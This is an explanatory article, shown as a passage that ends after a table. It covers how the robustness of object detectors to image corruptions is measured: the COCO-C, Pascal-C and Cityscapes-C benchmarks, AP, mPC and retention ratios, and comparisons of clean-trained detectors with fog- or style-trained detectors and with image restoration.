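# Comparing object detectors trained on corrupted images with a clean-trained baseline

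## What object detectors are and how their robustness is tested

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Object detectors are used in self-driving cars, security cameras, and environmental monitoring, among other areas.

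Most detectors are trained on clear photographs and lose accuracy on images degraded by blur, noise or fog. Researchers measure this loss either by running an ordinary detector, unchanged, on degraded images or by training detectors on degraded images and comparing them with the ordinary one. Both methods produce scores in the same units and in similar tables, so they are easy to confuse. Here, a clean-trained detector is one whose developers did not deliberately degrade the training images beyond standard augmentation such as flipping and resizing. A corruption-trained detector is one trained partly or wholly on deliberately degraded images.

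### The parts of a detector and how they learn

A detector has a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns the image into features, grids of numbers in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is the usual backbone in older work; many newer detectors use a transformer such as Swin. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers of several detectors. In YOLOv10-m, a mid-sized member of the fast YOLO family, eleven backbone layers shrink the image step by step. A 640 by 640 pixel input yields grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. The finer grids are suited to small objects and the coarser ones to large objects.

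The neck mixes these grids, so that fine detail and wider context end up together. A common design is the feature pyramid network, or FPN. The head then turns the mixed features into boxes, labels and confidence scores. (YOLO configuration files list the neck's layers under "head", so it is worth checking where a given paper draws the line.)

Detector heads vary. Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that still appears in most robustness tables, works in two stages. A small network proposes regions that might contain an object, then another network classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO models predict boxes directly from the feature grids. Open-vocabulary detectors add a text encoder so users can describe in words what to look for instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

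The backbone seems to matter most for robustness. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on artificially degraded images and found that models with similar backbones kept similar shares of their accuracy, largely regardless of the neck, the head or the amount of pre-training.

Detectors are usually trained in stages. In pre-training, the backbone learns another task, typically classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In fine-tuning, developers attach a neck and head and train the detector on images with labelled boxes. Open-vocabulary models go through more training. GLEE, for example, was pre-trained on 18 datasets in three stages. Degraded images can enter at any stage, so a detector is clean-trained only if every stage used clean images.

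### Scoring the boxes

A detector's box almost never exactly matches the one a human annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely they agree by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the true box around a dog is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 67%. This counts as a correct detection if the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 50%, but not if the threshold is 75%.

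Average precision (AP) builds on this. Suppose the test images contain three dogs and the detector returns four boxes labelled "dog". The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of dogs found so far).

| Confidence | IoU with a dog | Correct at 50%? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
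| 0.9 | 97% | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 10% | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 67% | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 0% | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, where the precision at each recall level is the highest reached at that level or any higher one. Here, precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis, 2/3 over the next third, and 0 over the last third because the detector never finds the third dog. The average is 0.556, or 55.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

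COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95% in steps of five. In the example, the box with 67% overlap passes at four thresholds and fails at six. When it fails, only the first dog counts and AP falls to 33.3. The average over all ten thresholds is 42.2. COCO's AP is that number averaged over the classes. The older Pascal VOC dataset uses only the 50% threshold, which gives a score called AP50. The same four boxes therefore score 55.6 on AP50 and 42.2 on COCO's measure, even without any image corruption.

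### The corruption benchmarks

The standard test images come from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), by Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues. They built three benchmarks, each by degrading the pixels of an existing dataset's test images and keeping the labels. They took the degradations, called corruptions, from ImageNet-C, a benchmark Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made for image classifiers, and adapted them to images of any size.

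COCO-C applies fifteen corruptions to the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) lists the corruptions in four groups, as follows.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

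Each of the fifteen corruptions has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), with uneven steps between them. Applying every corruption at every severity to each validation image produces 75 degraded versions of the validation set, or 375,000 images. Michaelis and colleagues meant these fifteen corruptions only for testing and supplied four others for use during development.

The design is useful because each corrupted image keeps the scene and labels of the original. A photograph taken in real fog differs from one taken in sunshine in many other ways, such as the cars, their distances and perhaps the camera. In COCO-C, the same dog stands in the same place with the same box around it, and only the pixels have changed. The exception is elastic transform, which shifts parts of the picture but leaves the boxes where they were. Some of the measured drop in performance therefore comes from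 a mismatch between image and labels, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*.

Pascal-C applies the recipe to the test set of Pascal VOC 2007, which has 20 classes and rather simple images. Cityscapes-C applies it to the validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects.

Three numbers summarise a detector's result, together with its clean score P, which is AP on the undegraded test images (AP50 for Pascal-C). The corrupted score, or mean performance under corruption (mPC), averages over all corruptions and severities:

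$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

Here $P_{c,s}$ is the score on the test set under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and 75 is the number of combinations. The drop and the retention ratio (rPC, for relative performance under corruption) follow from it:

$$\mathrm{drop} = P - \mathrm{mPC} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC} = 100\% \times \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P}$$

For Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO, Michaelis and colleagues reported a clean score of 36.3 and a corrupted score of 18.2. The drop is 36.3 − 18.2 = 18.1 points, and the retention ratio is 50.2%. (Dividing the printed scores gives 50.1%; rounding accounts for the difference.) MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* page, part of the documentation of a widely used open-source detection toolbox, lists the same figures and supplies a script for running the test. The same design, trained separately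 on each dataset, gave these results:

| Benchmark | Score used | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
| COCO-C | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes-C | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |

The Pascal-C drop is measured in AP50 points, so it cannot be compared with the other two, even though it looks the worst. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C share a scale, and the clean scores are almost equal, yet the Cityscapes detector lost six points more. Small objects are a plausible reason. Pathak and colleagues found that, within COCO, pixelation hurts detection of small objects more than detection of large ones.

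These averages also let gains offset losses. *Differences in Detection* (2026) matched detections object by object for a Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object) with a backbone designed for robustness. Gaussian noise at severity 3 still hurt its performance considerably. Unexpectedly, the detector also found some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones, which AP alone cannot show.

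Papers define "robustness" differently. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) uses it to mean the drop in score, so a higher value is worse. Pathak and colleagues define relative robustness as one minus the ratio of the drop to the clean score, which equals the retention ratio, so a higher value is better.

### From the 2019 figures to current detectors

The scores of 36.3 and 18.2 are old, though still useful for showing the arithmetic. The largest version of *RF-DETR* (2025) scores 60.1 on clean COCO images. Newer results for the older design, Faster R-CNN, also differ. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 37.6 on clean images and 17.5 on corrupted ones, a retention ratio of 46.5%.

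Newer detectors are more accurate on clean images but still lose much of that accuracy on corrupted ones. In the same comparison, YOLOv8s, a small model from 2023, fell from 46.1 to 25.5. It kept 55.3% of its clean score, which is higher than the 2019 figure, but its drop of 20.6 points is also larger. Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on a mixed version of the benchmark, in which each image gets a single corruption, and all four lost accuracy steadily as severity rose. They also warn that a detector may return few or no objects for a badly degraded image without indicating that the image was the problem.

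Open-vocabulary models vary more widely in robustness. Under Pathak and colleagues' own pixelation test, the largest GLEE model fell from 61.7 to 51.8, while the largest YOLO-World model fell from 47.5 to 12.6. The type of corruption makes as much difference as the model. *FACTOR* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, scores 43.3 in fog and 7.3 under pixelation on COCO-C, with an average of 21.6 over the fifteen corruptions. These are AP50 scores, so the 21.6 is not comparable with Faster R-CNN's 18.2. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tests open-vocabulary detectors at all five severities and finds that the unadapted model's AP approaches zero under strong noise and strong pixelation.

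### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

An evaluator who runs such a benchmark usually wants to know one of these things:

- How much does a condition harm ordinary detectors? Compare a clean-trained detector's score on the degraded images with the same detector's score on the clean originals.
- Does a training method help? Compare two detectors that differ only in that method, on the same degraded images and on the clean ones.
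- Which detector should go into service? Compare the finished candidates with one another, however their developers trained them, under the conditions expected at the site.

One set of results can serve all three, provided the reader compares the right cells. The method that Yang and colleagues propose picks out, early in training, the filters at the entrance of the backbone whose output changes least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the others with altered copies of these. They list each detector with and without it:

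| Detector | Training | Clean AP | Corrupted AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | standard | 37.6 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | with the method | 37.2 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv5s | standard | 39.8 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s | with the method | 39.1 | 22.1 |
| YOLOv8s | standard | 46.1 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv8s | with the method | 45.0 | 27.0 |

Corruption lowers the score of an ordinary YOLOv8s by 20.6 points, the difference across the "standard" row. In their taxonomy study, Becker and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They ran an unchanged YOLOv10-m on 59 degradations and reported each result relative to the clean images.

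Comparing the two YOLOv8s rows shows that the training method raises the model's score by 1.5 points on corrupted images and lowers it by 1.1 points on clean ones.

For someone buying a detector, the score that matters in the table is the highest on corrupted images, 27.0, however the detector achieved it. But that score weights all fifteen corruptions equally, and few sites encounter them in equal proportion. A working system also discards boxes below a fixed confidence cut-off, whereas AP summarizes performance over all cut-offs. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, therefore fixes each detector's cut-off before the test. On one of its two datasets, RT-DETR found 26% of the people at the mildest level of low light and none at the strongest.

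Comparing results from different detectors can greatly misstate the effect of the training method. YOLOv8s trained with the method scores 9.5 points higher than standard Faster R-CNN (27.0 versus 17.5), but 8 of those points come from switching detectors and only 1.5 from the training.

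## Why a clean-trained detector is held fixed as the reference

A detection score depends on the test images, their labels and the detector's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. To measure how fog affects detection, an evaluator changes the images and keeps the labels and weights fixed. A frozen detector, whose weights no longer change, returns the same boxes for the same pixels, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. So when the standard YOLOv8s loses 20.6 points on COCO-C, the changed pixels must be the cause.

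The comparison with the clean-trained detector is valid only if the rest of the procedure also stays the same. Input size, the confidence cut-off and the rule for discarding duplicate boxes all affect the score. The labels must also still fit the corrupted image, which is a problem with elastic transform because it can shift an object's edges away from its labelled box.

Any frozen detector could serve as the reference, including one trained on foggy images. Evaluators usually pick a clean-trained one, partly for convenience and partly because its training did not favour any of the test corruptions.

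### Cost, repeatability and exposure

Testing a detector takes far less computation than training one. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on hazy versions of COCO's 118,287 training images for 300 epochs, or passes through the whole set. This took about 48 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. Training for 300 epochs means processing an image about 35 million times and also adjusting the weights. The full COCO-C test processes 375,000 images, about one per cent of that number, without adjusting the weights.

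Using public weights for the reference makes the result repeatable. The developers of popular detectors publish their COCO-trained models, and toolboxes such as MMDetection distribute them, so two laboratories can download the same file and check each other's numbers. If each trained its own reference, the two detectors would differ slightly, because training usually shuffles the images and starts some of the weights at random values.

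A reference detector trained on Gaussian noise would probably lose little accuracy on noisy test images, so noise would look milder than fog merely because of the detector's training. Using a clean-trained detector avoids deliberately giving any test corruption this advantage. Its training data may still include similar effects, since standard augmentation often includes colour changes and large photo collections contain some naturally hazy or blurred pictures. Clean-trained detectors also differ from one another, so the choice among them affects the result.

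### Restoration methods scored by a public detector

This practice is easiest to see in image restoration, where a network takes a hazy, rainy or snowy picture and estimates the clean scene. Researchers traditionally score the network by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely the restored pixels match a clean original. Photographs taken in real haze have no clean original, so PSNR cannot be computed for them. Scoring with a detector requires only labelled boxes, which people can draw on the hazy photograph itself.

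Xue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CFANet*, built a single network for removing rain, haze and snow. They tested it on RTTS, a set of 4,322 real hazy photographs with boxes around people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. All five classes occur in COCO, so a COCO-trained detector can process the photographs without further training. The authors used YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, and changed only the restoration step in front of it:

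| Restoration before YOLOv8n | Precision | Recall | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.45 | 45.13 | 50.49 |
| WeatherRemover | 66.09 | 43.83 | 49.14 |
| DiffUIR | 66.84 | 45.24 | 50.78 |
| GridFormer | 66.28 | 46.19 | 51.81 |
| AdaIR | 67.28 | 47.15 | 52.93 |
| CFANet | 71.10 | 47.51 | 53.50 |

CFANet raises AP50 by 3.01 points. It leads AdaIR by 0.57 points, which is weak evidence from a single detector. WeatherRemover lowers AP50 by 1.35 points, although it restores synthetic outdoor haze quite well (30.00 decibels, against 31.25 for CFANet).

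When weather is added synthetically, the detector can also be tested on the clean originals. In *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images and ran it on COCO pictures with added haze, on restored versions and on the originals. They also ran RetinaNet on real hazy images from RTTS. WeatherNet is their own restoration method.

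| Restoration | Synthetic haze, Faster R-CNN | Real haze, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 50.1 |
| TransWeather | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Two-Stage | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| WeatherDiff | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| WGWS-Net | 36.8 | 49.7 |
| MWFormer | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| WeatherNet | 37.0 | 52.7 |
| Clean originals | 38.1 | not available |

The columns use different detectors and photographs, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. On synthetic haze, all six methods improve detection, and WeatherNet recovers 4.0 of the 5.1 points lost to haze. On real haze, four of the six make detection worse, including TransWeather, which lowers the score by 12.4 points.

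The "none" row, which gives the detector's score on unrestored images, is important here, but some papers omit it. In *Learning from Failure*, Cap and Cham (2026) scored five restoration methods with YOLOv12-Large on 1,000 rainy, hazy and snowy images, using labels carried over from the clean versions. Their method reached an AP of 35.3, and the next best, PromptIR, reached 31.2. Their table has no score for the unrestored or clean images, so it ranks the methods but does not show that any of them is better than no restoration.

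Zhao and colleagues offer one explanation for why a cleaner-looking picture can be harder for a detector. They measured how strongly a network's output changes when its input changes very slightly (the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input). The value was between 1 and 3.5 for the restoration network ConvIR on images with synthetic haze, and nearly ten times as large for the detector YOLOv8. Restoration can therefore leave traces that are too faint for a person to notice but still move boxes or change class labels. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because one network outputs pixels and the other outputs boxes and class scores, which have no common unit.

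WeatherRemover may have scored low because it erased detail that YOLOv8n needed, or because it kept that detail but added textures absent from YOLOv8n's training images. Testing with a frozen detector cannot distinguish these explanations, but training another detector on the altered images can help.

### The drone-fog experiment

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, tested clean-trained and fog-trained detectors side by side. The task was to find small drones in long-range pictures that consist mostly of sky. The authors took clear photographs, estimated the distance of every pixel with a program called MiDaS, and added fog with the standard formula for light passing through haze:

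$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the clean pixel, $I$ is the foggy one, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the estimated distance, scaled from 0 to 1. The variable $t$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through, and $\beta$ sets the fog's density, which takes five values: 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6.

Suppose a drone is 100 brightness levels darker than the sky behind it, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and both are at the greatest distance. At the middle density, $\beta$ = 1.6, about 20 levels of difference remain, so the drone is faint but still clearly present in the data. At the heaviest density, $\beta$ = 3.6, fewer than three levels remain, and rounding to whole numbers when the image is stored distorts even those, so the drone is nearly erased.

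The detection dataset had 5,834 images, split 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. The nano, small and medium sizes of one detector (YOLO11n, YOLO11s and YOLO11m) were trained on five versions of the training set. One version was clean. In the others, foggy copies replaced 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the clean images, each with a fog density picked at random from the five. Every version therefore had the same scenes and the same number of images, and the training settings were also the same.

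That made 15 detectors, each tested on 11 image sets: the clean images, five foggy versions and five restored versions of the foggy images. DehazeFormer, a transformer network trained on pairs of clean images and foggy copies, did the restoration. It was chosen from four candidates by how faithfully it restored the pixels of another drone dataset.

The clean-trained detectors' results were what we would expect from the restoration papers. As the fog thickened, recall fell much faster than precision, so the main failure was missing the drone, and false alarms did not rise much. AP fell along with recall. Restoration recovered part of the lost performance at all three detector sizes, most clearly in moderate and heavy fog, but the scores stayed below those on clean images.

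Training on foggy images raised the detectors' scores on foggy images close to the clean score, and restoration added little. In some cases detectors scored slightly higher on the foggy images than on the restored versions. Most of the gain came from including any foggy images in training, and the four fog-trained versions differed less from one another. To measure how unsteady each detector was, Pouladi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of AP across the five densities by the mean AP. The clean-trained detectors had the lowest mean AP and the most unsteady scores.

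They plotted these detection scores as curves and gave exact figures for a second experiment, on tracking. A tracker links the detector's boxes from frame to frame so as to follow each object through a video. The usual score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}}$$

All four counts run over the whole video. A perfect result is 1, and a detector that returns nothing gets 0. The score turns negative when the errors outnumber the true objects. The videos came from a different dataset, DUT Anti-UAV, and the authors made foggy and restored versions of each. These are some of the results with a tracker called ByteTrack:

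| Video, detector and fog | Training images | Clean video | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 02, YOLO11n, β = 1.6 | clean | 1.000 | 0.265 | 0.988 |
| | 50% foggy | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| | 100% foggy | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| Video 06, YOLO11s, β = 3.6 | clean | 0.995 | 0.140 | 0.485 |
| | 50% foggy | 0.990 | 0.540 | 0.360 |
| | 100% foggy | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.645 |
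| Video 02, YOLO11m, β = 3.6 | clean | 0.892 | 0.000 | −0.578 |
| | 50% foggy | 1.000 | 0.373 | 0.422 |
| | 100% foggy | 1.000 | 0.181 | 0.711 |

On Video 02 in moderate fog, the clean-trained YOLO11n scores 0.265 without restoration and 0.988 with it. The detector trained with fog in half its training images scores 0.988 on the same foggy frames without restoration. The drone was therefore still visible in the fog, and the clean-trained detector's low score came mostly from the mismatch between the foggy frames and its clean training images.

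In the second group, restoration more than triples the clean-trained detector's score and lowers the score of the detector trained only on fog by about a third. In the third group, restoration lowers the clean-trained YOLO11m's score far below zero, which means it makes a very large number of false detections, but considerably helps the detector trained only on fog.

Single rows like these can mislead, so it helps to average. These are the means of the published ByteTrack scores over all four videos and three detector sizes, at the heaviest fog:

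| Training images | Clean videos | Foggy | Restored | Cases where restoration helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 10 of 12 |
| 50% foggy | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 4 of 12 |
| 100% foggy | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 5 of 12 |

Restoration improves the clean-trained detectors' results by 0.24 on average, but it doesn't help the others or makes them slightly worse. An evaluator who ran only the top row would recommend installing the dehazer, while one who ran all three would train on foggy images and probably leave it out. Pouladi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which also found that training on bad-weather images generally improved detection more than restoring the images first.

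The test used only four videos, and every detector does badly on one of them, Video 10, even in clear weather. The training fog came from the same formula and the same five densities as the test fog, which is the easiest case for a fog-trained detector (seen and unseen corruptions can give very different results). No detector was tested on real fog. Even with these limits, a clean-trained detector's score can't be read as a measure of how much of the drone the fog has hidden, because every detector was tested on the same foggy frames.

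### The same dehazing methods under two kinds of training

In *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, a review of haze removal from satellite and aerial pictures, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on HazyDet, a collection of hazy drone photographs. They scored each method with a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images, then repeated the test with Faster R-CNN trained on dehazed images.

| Dehazing method | PSNR | AP50, clear-trained | AP, clear-trained | AP50, dehazed-trained | AP, dehazed-trained |
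|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 48.1 |
| SpA-GAN | 14.95 | 47.3 | 33.2 | 63.1 | 43.6 |
| LFD-Net | 15.70 | 51.9 | 36.8 | 63.5 | 44.6 |
| ASTA | 17.20 | 54.0 | 38.7 | 67.7 | 47.7 |
| DCIL | 16.03 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| DehazeFormer | 23.27 | 61.6 | 44.0 | 68.6 | 48.5 |
| PSMB-Net | 15.37 | 65.0 | 45.2 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

With the clear-trained detector, the six dehazing methods range from 47.3 to 65.0 AP50, a spread of 17.7 points. Training the detector on dehazed images shrinks the spread to 5.8 points. ASTA, for example, appears harmful with the clear-trained detector, where it scores 1.4 points below no dehazing. With training on dehazed images it scores 67.7, almost level with the best methods. ASTA's images evidently kept most of the information a detector needs, but in a form the clear-trained detector handled poorly.

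The methods keep the same order, apart from a tie in AP50 between ASTA and DCIL. So on this dataset the fixed detector ranked the dehazers correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. It was also a better guide than PSNR. DehazeFormer's PSNR is almost eight decibels higher than PSMB-Net's, but its scores are lower in every detection column. This is some reason for caution about the drone-fog experiment, where the dehazer was chosen by pixel fidelity and a different one might have helped the detectors more.

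Zhou and colleagues do not state which images they used to train the baseline detector, which scores 68.0 in the "none" row. If they used hazy images, the best dehazer adds only 0.9 points to what training on haze achieves by itself, much as in the drone experiment. If they used other images, comparing the dehazers with this baseline tells us less. The differences among the six dehazers do not depend on which images the baseline was trained on.

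The order can also change with the training images. The same review repeats the comparison for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, and scores it by mean IoU, the overlap measure applied to regions instead of boxes. With a network trained on clear images, PSMB-Net raises the score from 14.87 to 17.72 and so appears to help. With training on dehazed images, it scores 26.76, below the baseline of 30.95. DehazeFormer comes first both times. SpA-GAN's score barely changes, from 13.65 to 13.62, while the other five methods gain between 5.8 and 15.1 points from the change of training. SpA-GAN's output may have lost the boundaries between regions, since training on dehazed images did not raise its score.

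### Lost information and unfamiliar images

These results suggest a way to write down what the fixed detector measures. Let $P$ be its score on clean images and $F$ its score on degraded ones. Let $B$ be the best score that any detector could reach on the degraded images. Then

$$P - F = (P - B) + (B - F)$$

The first bracket is roughly the drop in score caused by information that the degradation destroyed. (Strictly, $P$ would have to be the best score attainable on clean images.) The second is the drop caused by unfamiliarity, meaning how badly the detector's training has prepared it for images like these. Testing a fixed clean-trained detector gives only $P$ and $F$, and therefore only the sum of the two drops.

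Nobody can observe $B$ directly, but any detector's score on the degraded images is a lower bound on it. On Video 06 in the heaviest fog, the clean-trained YOLO11s drops from 0.995 to 0.140, a loss of 0.855. The version trained only on foggy images reaches 0.960, so $B$ is at least 0.960. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for at least 0.820 of the loss, and destroyed information for at most 0.035. Restoration raises the clean-trained detector's score only to 0.485, so someone judging by that result alone might conclude that the fog had destroyed about half of what the tracker needed.

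For this reason, the scores from training on dehazed images give a useful lower bound on $B$, rather than the upper bound on detectability in dehazed images that Zhou and colleagues describe. The scores are the best that Faster R-CNN reached with one training recipe, and a stronger detector could exceed them.

If a fixed detector scores well on degraded images, they still contain the information needed for detection, but a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone. On Video 10, the clean-trained YOLO11n falls from 0.245 to 0.000 in the heaviest fog, and the version trained only on foggy images scores 0.078. The fog may have erased the drone, which covers only a few pixels, or a detector trained on a better set of images might still find it.

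Some users cannot retrain their detector, such as the owner of a camera with a locked built-in one. They can ignore the split and use $F$, because their detector will run in fog with its existing weights. For them, a dehazer that raises YOLO11s from 0.140 to 0.485 is a real improvement. Someone who can retrain should compare 0.485 with 0.960.

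## Absolute scores, drops and ratios

An evaluator who tests one frozen detector under several conditions can report the corrupted score, the drop or the retention ratio. All three rank the conditions in the same order because the clean score doesn't change. Two different detectors usually have different clean scores, so which one looks more robust can depend on the measure used.

Suppose detector B is a candidate to replace detector A. B has the smaller drop if

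$$\mathrm{mPC}_B - \mathrm{mPC}_A > P_B - P_A$$

and the higher retention ratio if

$$\frac{\mathrm{mPC}_B}{\mathrm{mPC}_A} > \frac{P_B}{P_A}$$

The drop depends on changes in points and the ratio on changes in proportion. B can therefore look better than A on both measures while scoring worse on clean and corrupted images alike, as long as its score is lower by more points and by a larger proportion on clean images.

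### Training on painted textures

This happened in an experiment that Michaelis and colleagues ran to make detectors more robust. Earlier work had suggested that classifiers cope better with corruption if they rely less on texture and more on shape. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A fast method called AdaIN gave each training photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting and left the labelled boxes unchanged.

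They trained the same Faster R-CNN on three sets of images: the ordinary photographs, painted versions of them, and both together. Each time, the backbone started from ordinary ImageNet pre-training. None of the fifteen test corruptions appeared in training.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (AP) | standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
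| | stylised only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6% |
| | combined | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes (AP) | standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |
| | stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.5% |
| | combined | 36.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 | 47.4% |
| Pascal VOC (AP50) | standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
| | stylised only | 68.0 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 73.5% |
| | combined | 80.4 | 56.2 | 24.2 | 69.9% |

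On COCO, the stylised-only detector has the best ratio and by far the smallest drop, but the worst corrupted score. Its clean score is 41% lower than with standard training and its corrupted score is 23% lower, so its ratio is higher only because the clean score is lower by a larger percentage.

On Cityscapes the same recipe does help on corrupted images. The clean score falls by 22%, but the corrupted score rises by 2.5 points, from 12.2 to 14.7. The corrupted score also rises by 1.4 points on Pascal VOC, but it falls by 4.1 points on COCO. The ratios don't reflect this difference because they rise on all three datasets, by 15 points on COCO, 18 on Cityscapes and 13 on Pascal VOC.

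Combined training gives the highest corrupted score on all three datasets and costs 1.7 clean points on COCO and 0.1 on each of the others. It beats stylised-only training on clean and corrupted images alike, everywhere, and still has the lower ratio and the larger drop everywhere. (The combined set has twice as many images. If the number of epochs stayed the same, as the training details suggest, the detector also took about twice as many training steps, and some of its gain may come from that.)

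The authors also ran the Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds realistic synthetic fog to the same street scenes at three densities. These are the AP scores:

| Training images | Clear | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Combined | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

Stylised-only training has a higher ratio than standard training at every fog density, with 92% against 83% in light fog and 79% against 51% in dense fog. But its absolute score is 4.0 points lower in light fog, 0.4 lower in medium fog and 3.8 higher in dense fog. The choice between the two detectors therefore depends on how thick the fog gets at the site, which can't be seen from the ratio alone.

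The drop and the ratio can also contradict each other. In another test, Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on daytime driving photographs from a collection called BDD100K and tested them on photographs taken at night:

| Training images | Day | Night | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 71.7% |
| Stylised only | 24.0 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 70.0% |
| Combined | 30.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75.0% |

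Here stylised-only training has the smallest drop and the lowest ratio. It scores 6.0 points lower than standard training by day and 4.7 points lower at night. The night loss is smaller in points but larger as a share of the score, at 22% against 20% by day. The differences are small, and the night photographs show different scenes from the daytime ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of darkness with other changes. With real photographs, a ratio can exceed 100%. The combined detector scored 28.0 on rainy pictures from the same collection, many of which show only wet roads, against 27.7 in clear weather.

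### Better backbones and better heads

The same problem arises without any special training. Michaelis and colleagues downloaded detectors trained on ordinary COCO images and ran them on COCO-C. Some use a different backbone, such as ResNeXt-101, a larger and more accurate relative of ResNet-50. Others keep ResNet-50 but change the head, such as Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several steps.

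| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
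| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

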